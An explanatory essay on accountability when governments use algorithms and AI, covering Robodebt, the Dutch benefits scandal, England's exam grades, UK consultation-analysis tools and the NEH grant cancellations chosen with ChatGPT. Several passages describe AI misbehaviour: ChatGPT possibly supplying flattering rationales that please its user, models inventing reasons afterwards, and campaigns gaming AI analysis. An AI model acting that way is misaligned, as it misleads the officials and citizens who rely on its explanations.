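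According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". That department handled welfare policy, while the Department of Human Services was developing the scheme. A royal commission later found no evidence that the Department of Human Services received the advice at the time. According to the commission, a February 2015 briefing to the social services minister still said that averaging would need a change in the law. The briefing also linked the scheme to about 867,000 checks and savings of roughly $1 billion. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

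The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Human Services official had intentionally misled colleagues in the policy department while they prepared that proposal. The department responsible for the law had raised a correct objection early, but the ministers who could have acted on it did not have it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended attaching the legal advice itself to any version of a proposal that goes to other agencies or cabinet ministers. That seems a sensible rule for machine summaries too, because a language model that shortens a proposal could drop such an objection without anyone intending to mislead.

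Checks outside the two departments did little better. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. The anti-corruption commission found that a senior official in the policy department intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme resumed after a pause for improvements, probably in a stronger position than if nobody had investigated.

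People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten told parliament of 424 tribunal decisions against averaging. Each ruling dealt with one person's debt, and The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's finding that Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The tribunal's first-level rulings were not public, but an appeal by either department to the second level would have made the argument public. Accepting the individual defeats therefore kept the argument out of public view.

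The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). There was about one tribunal ruling for every 900 of them. Most of the others probably paid, gave up, or assumed the mistake was theirs.

The scheme ended after the argument reached the Federal Court, where hearings are public and the government had to defend the method itself. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that aspects of averaging broke social security law. In November, nearly five years after the first legal warning, the government conceded a test case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought for one recipient and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

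Several of the royal commission's 57 recommendations would make a repeat of Robodebt harder. They include publishing important first-level tribunal rulings, telling people in plain language when an agency automates decisions, and letting independent experts examine the rules in the software. Terry Carney, a legal scholar who ruled against income averaging as a tribunal member in March 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such schemes.

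### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose some childcare benefit claims for inspection. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Families could not contest their risk scores because they didn't know they had been scored. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that even the officials who inspected the claims did not learn why the model had flagged a claim.

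Much of the harm came from a rule that people applied. If parents could not document their full share of a year's childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that had received €12,000 and could not prove a €300 payment could owe the full €12,000.

Families objected, but the authority handled their objections badly. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families who had lost their benefit when the authority suspected their childminding agency of fraud. The authority had asked for more evidence without saying clearly what was missing, and had left objections unanswered well past the legal deadline. In March 2017 one of its legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, had written in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her managers did not act on it.

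Dutch parents who went to court usually failed as well, because the highest administrative court agreed that the law required the all-or-nothing rule. In October 2019 the court changed its interpretation, although Parliament had not changed the law, and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. Australian claimants, by contrast, had won their cases, but the agency there carried on as before.

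The families were eventually heard thanks to a persistent lawyer, two news organisations and a few members of parliament who kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing a harsh law and the courts for upholding it for years. The government resigned in January 2021.

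### England's 2020 exam grades

When the pandemic closed England's schools in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to award A-level grades, which decide university places. Teachers submitted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted the spread of grades from the school's results in the previous three years, adjusted for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned them to pupils in rank order. If one pupil in ten usually got an A, the top two in a similar class of 20 would get an A, even if their teacher thought five deserved one. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, and this tended to favour private schools.

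The Royal Statistical Society offered experts in the spring but objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual wanted them to sign. In July the House of Commons Education Committee warned about fairness and weak appeal rights. These concerns changed little, perhaps because pupils had not yet received grades they could challenge.

Pupils got their results on Thursday 13 August, two days after Scotland had abandoned a similar system. 39% of the grades were lower than the ones teachers had submitted, and pupils protested outside the education ministry. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government reversed their policy and gave each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. In September, Ofqual's chair told the Education Committee that the fundamental mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept the approach.

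Nobody had shown that the teachers' grades were more accurate than the algorithm's. After the reversal, about 38% of A-level grades in England were A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019, and universities had to find places for many more qualified applicants than they had planned. The protest removed an unfairness to strong pupils at weak schools, but it did so by making almost everyone's grades more generous.

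### Why the pupils won and the claimants lost

The three cases look quite different when set against what the hospital manager needed.

| What a challenger needs | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Exam grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing that a system was used | Early letters did not explain the averaging | Families did not know about the risk scores | Everyone knew |
| Reasons | An apparent mismatch in income | Often unclear which documents were missing | Pupils could blame their school's past results |
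| Data and method | Recipients had to find old payslips | Families received incomplete or blacked-out files | Ofqual published a 319-page technical report on results day |
| Time | Years of separate appeals | Long waits for answers to objections | University places at stake within weeks |
| Standing | Recipients could appeal | Parents could appeal | Only schools could appeal, on narrow grounds |
| Someone able to change the result | The tribunal could cancel a debt but not the scheme | Judges thought the law left them no choice | Ministers and Ofqual could reverse it in a day |

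Pupils had the weakest formal right of appeal but won in four days, while claimants in the other two countries had proper appeals and took years to win. The right of appeal did not stop the scheme in either country, but it is still worth having, because hundreds of Australians escaped false debts through the tribunal.

Hundreds of thousands of pupils learned their grades on the same morning and could compare them. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, and many recipients couldn't have known that others had the same problem. Pupils also attracted more public sympathy than people the government suspected of overclaiming benefits. Reversing the exam results was also easy because the teachers' grades already existed. Ending Robodebt meant giving up expected savings and admitting that the government had been taking money unlawfully.

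### No letter and no visible alternative

Robodebt and the exam model were both general policies, but they produced decisions about named people, which gave those people something to contest. A winter plan produces no such decision, and the rural hospital manager may never learn that software ranked an option she would have preferred just below the one the ministry chose. The alternative is obvious in a benefit claim, because the agency either pays or doesn't, but somebody has to think of the alternatives to a general policy. If the software shows a minister only the top five of 40 options, there is no one to argue for the other 35.

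An appeal over one person's score can miss what that person objects to. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a tool in Santa Clara County, California, that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. This may be a good use of money, because the savings could help others. But the tool could give low priority to young people who cost little now and will suffer more over a lifetime. A young man who doesn't get a home could ask the county to recheck his score and find that it was correct. His real objection would be to the tool's goal, which a caseworker cannot change.

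This difficulty is common, because a prediction system often changes policy for everyone it scores. Liu, Raji and colleagues point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) that officials can decide what to do with a prediction, while the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest it. Even finding out which systems exist can be hard. Levy and colleagues recount that New York City appointed a task force on automated decisions in 2018 but was reluctant to give it data on the systems in use. The members spent months failing to agree on a definition of these systems, and debated whether a spreadsheet might count.

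General policy has challengers that a benefit claim lacks. Newspapers, opposition parties and lobbyists pay attention to a national hospital plan, and an association of care-home owners can object more effectively than almost any benefit claimant. Publishing a formula can also help critics, as it did with the American tariffs. People without lobbyists or expertise depend more on public consultation, where anyone can write in before the government decides. Some governments now use AI to process the responses.

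### AI and public consultations

The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for the civil service, developed a tool called Consult to analyse the answers. For each question, a language model drafts a list of themes, such as "cost" or "safety", which officials edit and approve. The model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme appears.

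Consult's first test on a live consultation was about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) had officials check the themes that Consult assigned to every response. The team then tested Consult on evidence about the water industry. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a later, larger test, in which 125 people checked answers about reforms to health and disability benefits. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when the software misses a theme or adds a wrong one.

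| Consultation | Responses whose themes reviewers left unchanged | F1 score | Responses with a point that reviewers found missing from the list | Median checking time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic procedures | 60% | 0.76 | 14% | 23 seconds |
| Water industry | 64–69% | 0.79–0.82 | About 12% | Not given |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 4.5% | 19 seconds |

These are good results for a subjective task. In the benefits test, two reviewers chose identical themes for only 65% of responses, and their F1 score against each other was 0.71. The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult agreed with reviewers more than the reviewers agreed with each other.

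That comparison is biased in Consult's favor because the reviewers started from its answers and changed what they disliked. When two editors correct the same draft separately, their versions usually differ more from each other than from the draft. Suppose each reviewer leaves 73% of responses alone and they choose which ones to change independently. Both would then leave only 53% alone, even if every change was a matter of taste. The comparison doesn't show that Consult is as good as a person working from scratch.

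The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) offers a better test, using a rival tool. It compares the tool's themes with those of people who had not seen its output. The tool found 124 of their 165 themes, or 75%. In live consultations, where officials reviewed and edited the tool's list, the figure was 90%. The tool's F1 score for assigning themes to responses was 0.75 in the blind test and 0.93 in the live one. The questions differed and the tool improved between the tests, but some of the gap probably comes from people accepting the tool's suggestions, as the department acknowledges.

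The savings are large, but smaller for a whole consultation than for sorting responses alone. DSIT's *Consult*, an official transparency record from May 2025, reports that the software sorted a sample in three minutes, compared with six hours for people, and cost 400 times less. The Department for Transport estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of a whole medium-sized consultation. The saving is smaller because people still have to check the themes and write the report. Incubator for AI's *Insights* notes that when officials used Consult's software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, they still had to read all of them to write the full report.

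AI analysis of public consultations is spreading to smaller public bodies. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot for consultations on local plans, which set out where homes and businesses may go. The analysis would give planning officers more time for judgment. In the United States, HUD's SweetREX was also meant to group public comments on proposed repeals.

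### What happens to a rare objection

Suppose the health ministry consults on its winter plan and receives 20,000 responses. Three care-home managers write that their insurance does not cover patients who need oxygen. If they are right, a large part of the plan will fail. A chart of themes might show that 38% of respondents worry about cost and 22% about travel, but include the insurance problem only under "concerns about care-home capacity".

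The published tests were mostly not designed to detect this. The Incubator for AI reasons that officials care more about which themes are most common than about exact counts, so it checked whether Consult ranked the themes in roughly the same order as reviewers did. In the benefits test, it excluded from this check any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question. For a question with 5,000 responses, that would exclude a point made by nearly 250 people. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as raising something that was not on the list of themes. The team reasonably took this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% is roughly 3,200 responses, and some could contain the most important objection.

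In the Scottish test, Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it raised a point that no theme covered. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times, though some of those labels were mistakes or only marked a negative comment. The reviewers later felt that Consult's first, longer list of themes had covered most of the points, and that they should have changed its suggestions less. Most of the points were therefore lost when the list was shortened, and Consult seldom flagged that they were missing.

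Human analysts also lose rare points. They usually draw up themes from a sample, often 100 to 200 responses, and in very large consultations they may never read the rest. A random sample of 200 from the 20,000 winter responses would have about a 3% chance of including any of the three managers. Software processes every response. In the early test that DSIT reports, people made procedural errors, such as skipping part of a response, in about 2.5% of cases, and the software made none.

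The transport ministry's tool has a separate step for finding rare points that could matter to policy, called "golden insights". This design is much better for people who want to challenge a recommendation, because their objection does not have to be popular. In live consultations the software found 90% of the golden insights on the final lists, but officials had built those lists by editing the software's suggestions. No blind test has measured how many rare points it misses. The ministry also found that the model's confidence was almost the same for every classification tested, including those that reviewers thought were wrong, so officials cannot simply check the cases where the model is unsure.

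Newer models would probably do better at this. DSIT's record lists GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A current model could search all 20,000 responses for any factual claim that would make an option unworkable, but somebody has to ask it to, and a team that sees consultation as counting opinions might not think to ask. The Department for Transport's report warns against that view. People choose whether to respond, so the percentages do not represent the public, and a common theme is not necessarily an important one.

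AI analysis may also change what people write. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation asks whether respondents will game the software to make their views more prominent, much as companies write web pages for search engines. Organised campaigns have the most to gain from this. Language models make it easy to send thousands of differently worded letters making the same point, which would look like a popular theme on a dashboard. A tool that ranks themes by frequency is more vulnerable to this than one that looks for new reasons. The foundation suggests having people discuss a policy with one another, for example in citizens' panels, instead of only speeding up existing surveys.

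The public seems fairly comfortable with Consult. The Incubator for AI held 18 sessions with 144 members of the public and found strong support, partly because participants liked having people check the results. That support may depend on people continuing to check. Reviewers in Scotland wanted to stop checking every response once they trusted the software enough, and the Department for Transport already treats a formal check of how its tool assigns themes as optional.

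A respondent has no direct way to challenge how Consult classifies an answer. According to DSIT's record, the tool has no appeals process because it "makes no decisions", and complaints go to the department that ran the consultation. The record also lists unresolved legal concerns about ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response. A minister still formally decides on the winter plan. But if the software files the insurance warning under "capacity" and no official opens the original response, the three managers will lose their chance to change the plan and have no way of knowing.

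## Who answers for the decision

Suppose the three care-home managers were right about their insurance. By January the ministry has paid for places that cannot take patients who need oxygen, the wards are full, and a parliamentary committee asks why nobody saw the problem coming. The minister passes the question to the official who approved the plan. The official had checked a draft that a language model wrote from one program's ranking of the options and another's summary of the consultation. She can't explain why the draft left out the insurance problem, because she had never heard of it.

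Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor, such as a minister or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A ministry that publishes its scoring formula but never has to answer questions about it is transparent but not accountable.

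When no analyst wrote the reasons for a recommendation, the first thing lost is a reliable explanation. An analyst who preferred care homes to hospital beds could tell the committee which alternatives she had considered, whom she had phoned and what they had told her. The official who approved a model's draft can ask the model for its reasons, but it may invent them afterwards, as it may invent the weights it gives for a ranking. The committee can still see that the plan failed, but it will struggle to judge whether anyone was careless, dishonest or just unlucky, and therefore whether anyone should lose their job.

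The minister is still formally responsible for the plan, as before. People also invent reasons after the event, but a committee can check their answers by cross-examining them, reading their emails and putting the same questions to their colleagues. Because there were people to question, Australian investigators could establish years later that officials had misled others about Robodebt.

### Blame without control

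Consequences can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system had little control over what happened but takes the blame for the failure, and this protects the system and its makers.

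One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board. The pilots made mistakes, but years of relying on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at that height.

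An official who has a few minutes to approve each of several hundred recommendations is in a similar position. Ben Green objects to human oversight rules partly because they create such positions and let agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer. Punishing the official would also do little to prevent the next error, because whoever set her workload and chose the software would have no new reason to change them.

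However, the idea can be used to excuse too much. An official who had the time, information and authority to stop a bad recommendation, but approved it unread, deserves some blame. A forum has to find out how much control each person really had, because job titles and signatures don't reliably show this.

### The humanities grants

In 2026 a federal court in New York had to decide who was responsible for a mass cancellation of grants. DOGE staff had chosen the grants with ChatGPT's help and sent the letters under the name of an agency head who had objected to some of the cuts. Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

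The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research. Panels of outside experts review each proposal, then staff make recommendations, then a council with 26 private members advises the chair, who decides. Chairs accepted the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The agency almost never ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

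In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and some related subjects, as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience in government or grant management. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into lists, including one called "Craziest Grants".

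Fox then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cut among those that staff had rated not applicable. He submitted the short description of each grant with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to respond "factually" in fewer than 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the experts' reviews.

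ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, because the project celebrated the period's architecture and culture. It answered yes for digitising old broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, because sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes inclusion. It also flagged a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, but its explanation only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It flagged discussions about Chinese American veterans but not a programme for veterans in West Texas, which it said "focuses on veterans".

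McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, although it answered no to some descriptions. The words "at all" in the question may explain as much about its answers, because nearly any project about people relates to diversity in some way. A current model would probably write more sensible explanations, but the question would still be ambiguous, and the model might flag just as many grants.

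Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales, but he could see that some were weak. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where the rationale showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". In the same email he conceded that "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected McDonald's recommendation.

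The day before McDonald's email, Fox had told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh admitted under oath that they had received no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Fox sent most of the terminations on 2 April from an address outside the agency's official channels, with McDonald's typed signature. The letters said the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, but did not say what was wrong with any particular project.

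DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, including those for the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. McMahon puts the total at more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million, while DOGE claimed savings of $163 million. Some accounts of how the cancellations hurt people come only from the plaintiffs' complaints. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who had a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade, alleges that the agency had required her to take a year's leave from her university to write it.

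Not all of these decisions depended on ChatGPT. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants. But McMahon counts 1,057 that DOGE ended because they had been linked to DEI, some of them through ratings by NEH staff. DOGE ended the rest because the Biden administration had awarded them.

The NEH had an unusually thorough process of human review, and DOGE had access to some of that work. NEH staff had already judged the grants that Fox put to ChatGPT, and he used the model to find reasons to overrule them.

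### Why the judge would not blame ChatGPT

Two groups of scholars and writers sued in May 2025. In March 2026 they asked for a ruling without a trial (American Historical Association, *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, 2026), and McMahon ruled for them two months later.

The government's lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this, concluding that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, those classifications are its own. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and decided that the answer would count against a grant. Nobody could name a case in which Fox had read one of ChatGPT's DEI rationales, disagreed with it and kept the grant. When lawyers questioned Fox about particular answers, he defended them.

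A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar conclusion about a business in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay. Neither decision is surprising, since employers have long answered for their tools and staff. An explicit ruling is still useful, because agencies then have less to gain from making it seem that nobody decided anything.

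McMahon also refused to treat McDonald as the person who had decided. McDonald testified that he was "the final decider", but he couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. She called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald fits Elish's description only in part. He had little control over the list and his name was on the letters, but he could have refused to let DOGE use it.

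The plaintiffs won on three constitutional and statutory grounds:

- **Free speech.** The government may choose its own message, but the NEH funds private scholars who speak for themselves. DOGE withdrew their money because it associated their work with a disfavoured viewpoint or with the previous president.
- **Equal protection.** In hundreds of cases, the stated rationale was that a project concerned a particular race, sex or other protected group. Asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, Fox answered, "It's focused on a singular race."
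- **Lack of authority.** Congress gave the power over these grants to the agency's chair. It gave DOGE none.

McMahon did not hold that choosing grants with a chatbot is unlawful, or that poor reasoning made the cuts unlawful. She did not decide the plaintiffs' additional claim that the cuts were arbitrary under the statute that governs how federal agencies act. If the chair himself had asked ChatGPT which projects seemed least useful to the public, the first and third grounds would have been much harder to argue. Ascher reads the case as a warning that plans to hand regulatory decisions to language models "will not work". His reading goes further than the ruling, although other law may support it.

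A single trial judge, McMahon, made the decision, and its most vulnerable part is probably her finding that she could hear the case. The government argued that disputes about grants belong in a specialised court, which awards money but generally cannot cancel an unlawful decision. The Supreme Court partly accepted that argument in two 2025 emergency orders in other grant cases. McMahon held that those cases were different because the plaintiffs in this one relied on the Constitution. Ascher's article of 2 July doesn't mention an appeal, but the government normally has 60 days to file one, and that period had not ended when the article was published.

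By Bovens's definition, the lawsuit achieved a lot, but slowly. It forced an explanation that was missing from the letters, though the plaintiffs complained that officials had failed to preserve some messages. The judgment covered everyone in the certified class, unlike the tribunal rulings on individual Robodebt debts. The people responsible faced mild consequences. McMahon declared the terminations void and ordered the government to withdraw them, but she did not order it to pay the grants immediately, and she imposed no penalty on Fox or Cavanaugh. By then 13 months had passed, longer than many of the grants were due to last.

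### When the adviser says it only advises

The government had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory" and that freedom of information law therefore did not apply to it. It also told McMahon that McDonald had made the decisions. If she had accepted both claims, the people who made the choices would have counted only as advisers, and responsibility would have fallen to an official who could not explain those choices.

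Decision-support tools create the same difficulty even when no one acts in bad faith. Britain's Consult tool officially "makes no decisions", but the official who uses it may not know why it grouped two responses together.

The Court of Justice of the European Union closed one version of this accountability gap in December 2023. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a woman, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA said it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision, but the bank could not have explained the score because SCHUFA had calculated it.

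The woman relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, for example where a national law authorises the decision and protects the person's interests. The court held that producing the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

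This ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a person who nearly always agrees with the machine, but it leaves open how often that person must disagree. A bank that follows the score 99% of the time clearly draws strongly on it, but a bank that follows it 80% of the time might or might not. As with judges who follow risk scores, the rate alone doesn't show whether anybody exercised judgment.

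The ruling also doesn't help much with general policy. Suppose software ranks care homes above ward beds and the minister accepts its ranking every year. The ranking determines where thousands of people receive care, but it is not a decision about any individual based on their personal data, so a patient in a corridor could not use Article 22 to challenge it.

### What the law covers now

Most rules about automated decisions have the same limit, because lawmakers had loans, jobs and benefit claims in mind.

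The EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. People affected by certain decisions can ask what role the system played.

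These duties apply to listed uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits or which emergency patient a hospital treats first. They generally do not cover software that advises a ministry on how many beds the hospital should have. The Act also exempts some systems that only carry out preparatory tasks. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, the new date is August 2028.

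Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, is a better starting point for decision support because it covers systems that assist an official as well as those that replace one. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it, tell people about it and explain the decisions. The requirements get stricter as the impact becomes more serious, and at the two highest of four levels a person must make the final decision. But the directive concerns administrative decisions about clients, the people and businesses that a department serves. It therefore covers a model that helps to assess one applicant's visa but not one that helps to design the immigration system.

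In the United States, the White House budget office issued guidance on federal AI on 3 April 2025, the day after Fox sent most of the termination letters. Agencies must test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. They must also train the people who use it and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. These requirements could cover some general policies, depending on how an agency interprets "principal basis". But the guidance is an instruction from one part of government to others, and outsiders generally can't sue to enforce it.

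An older American law applies to general policy much more directly, although it contains nothing about AI. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, agencies must normally consult the public before they make or repeal a rule, and they must explain the result. Courts can cancel a rule if the explanation is inadequate. In a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had scrapped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags. The new administration was entitled to change policy, but the agency had left out the obvious option of simply requiring airbags and had not explained why.

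McMahon also cites a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason was contrived. Together these cases would cause problems for an agency that repealed housing rules on SweetREX's advice, because a finding that no statute requires a rule is not a policy reason for repealing it. If officials asked a model to write a policy justification afterwards, a court might find that this was not the agency's real reason.

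The duty to give reasons has large gaps. The act does not bind Congress or the president, so it did not require President Trump to justify the value of φ in the tariff formula. Rules about grants and benefits are exempt from the act's requirement to consult the public. Courts usually accept a reasonable explanation even when they would have chosen differently, and a language model can write a reasonable-sounding explanation for almost any decision.

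| Rule | Does it cover advice to an official? | Does it reach general policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the decision draws strongly on an automated score | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for listed uses, from December 2027 | Rarely |
| Canada's directive | Yes | No, only decisions about clients |
| US federal AI guidance | Yes, if AI is a principal basis for the decision | Possibly, but outsiders generally can't enforce it |
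| US Administrative Procedure Act | Yes, whatever tool the agency used | Yes for agency rules, but not for acts of Congress or the president |

English law imposes no general duty to give reasons for a policy, but it does regulate consultations. Courts expect a public body to give people enough information to respond intelligently, and then to consider their answers conscientiously. The three care-home managers might argue that nobody conscientiously considered their warning, because software had filed it under "capacity". It is an open question whether a dashboard and a sample of responses are enough to meet the courts' standard. To make their argument, the managers would first have to find out what had happened to their warning.

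### Who used AI, and for what?

None of these rules helps if a forum can't find out that officials used AI. When McMahon first asked for the documents behind the grant cuts, the government gave her 27. They contained nothing about ChatGPT, the keyword searches or how DOGE had chosen the grants. After she ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. She found that it had misrepresented the first set as complete.

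Departments can also lack the information themselves. In April, a minister told the British parliament in a written answer that Ministry of Defence officials may use approved AI tools to help draft policy and legislation, and that responsibility for approving the results "rests with officials" (Pollard, 2026, *Ministry of Defence*). In November, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that a freedom of information request had revealed that the ministry keeps no central record of which policy documents staff wrote with AI, and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces.

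The two answers are consistent, and the first is sensible as far as it goes. An official should answer for a paper she approves, whether she drafted it by hand or with a model. But if a defence policy rested on an invented figure, the ministry might not know whether a model had invented it, or which other papers had the same problem. The official would be the easiest person to blame. A central register has drawbacks too. Staff now use AI for so many small tasks that recording every corrected sentence would be pointless. Recording only when a model chose the options, ranked them or wrote the reasons would be much more manageable.

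The American government publishes an inventory of its AI uses, in which agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. But agencies decide what to report, and HUD's inventory omitted SweetREX. An inventory also lists systems rather than decisions. Even if an agency had perfectly recorded its use of ChatGPT to summarise documents, a grantee would not have learned from the entry that somebody had asked ChatGPT about her book.

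### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo thinks AI could improve accountability. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he argues that American government has faced the same dilemma since 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Difficult problems require expert agencies, but the more expert an agency becomes, the less courts, politicians and the public can understand what it does. He quotes Justice John Paul Stevens's remark about a technical case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

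Lawmakers and courts responded by demanding records, reasons and disclosure. Caputo argues that each demand made particular decisions easier to review, but that together they made government slow and hard to follow. In his example, the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation, although the law requires a "concise" one.

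Overseers need what Caputo calls "scrutability", which means being able to understand the reasons, evidence and trade-offs behind a decision and to identify who was responsible for it. Until now they have needed scarce experts to read the records. A language model could translate technical material, pick out the assumptions that matter and let a judge or a campaign group ask questions about thousands of pages at little cost. Agencies could then remain sophisticated and be easier to oversee.

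He proposes three changes to the law:

- A **model and system dossier** would extend the official record of a decision to the AI behind it, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
- A **material-model-change trigger** would define when updating a model amounts to changing the rule it applies, so that the agency has to go through a new legal process.
- Under **deference to audit**, courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had properly audited its AI, instead of deferring to its expertise.

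The second proposal addresses a problem that existing law mostly does not cover. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort 100,000 applications a year, and its supplier replaces the model in June. If the new version sorts 2% of the applications differently, 2,000 people a year get a different result, although nobody has amended a rule. An agency that made the same change by rewriting its criteria might have to consult the public first.

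The humanities case gives Caputo's main claim some support. A spreadsheet recorded Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers, with a stated reason for each grant. Ascher notes that such explicit evidence of discrimination is extremely rare in constitutional cases. If Fox had read the descriptions himself and written only yes or no beside each, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to prove why he cut the grants. Cheap AI analysis can also expose weak evidence, as Gao and Xiao's retests of published findings showed.

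But the spreadsheet helped only after a court forced the government to hand it over, and it was revealing partly because Fox had been careless. An official who expected a lawsuit would word the question more blandly. The answers also didn't show who had made the final decision. The plaintiffs established that from emails and sworn testimony. A dossier would not have helped McDonald either, because DOGE would first have had to tell him that there was a model to document.

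The spreadsheet also illustrates the critics' worry about "values laundering". Its "DEI Rationale" column presented a contested political label as a fact about each project, and McDonald ended up arguing about whether individual projects fitted the label. But the values were poorly hidden, since the question was in plain English and a judge easily saw its purpose.

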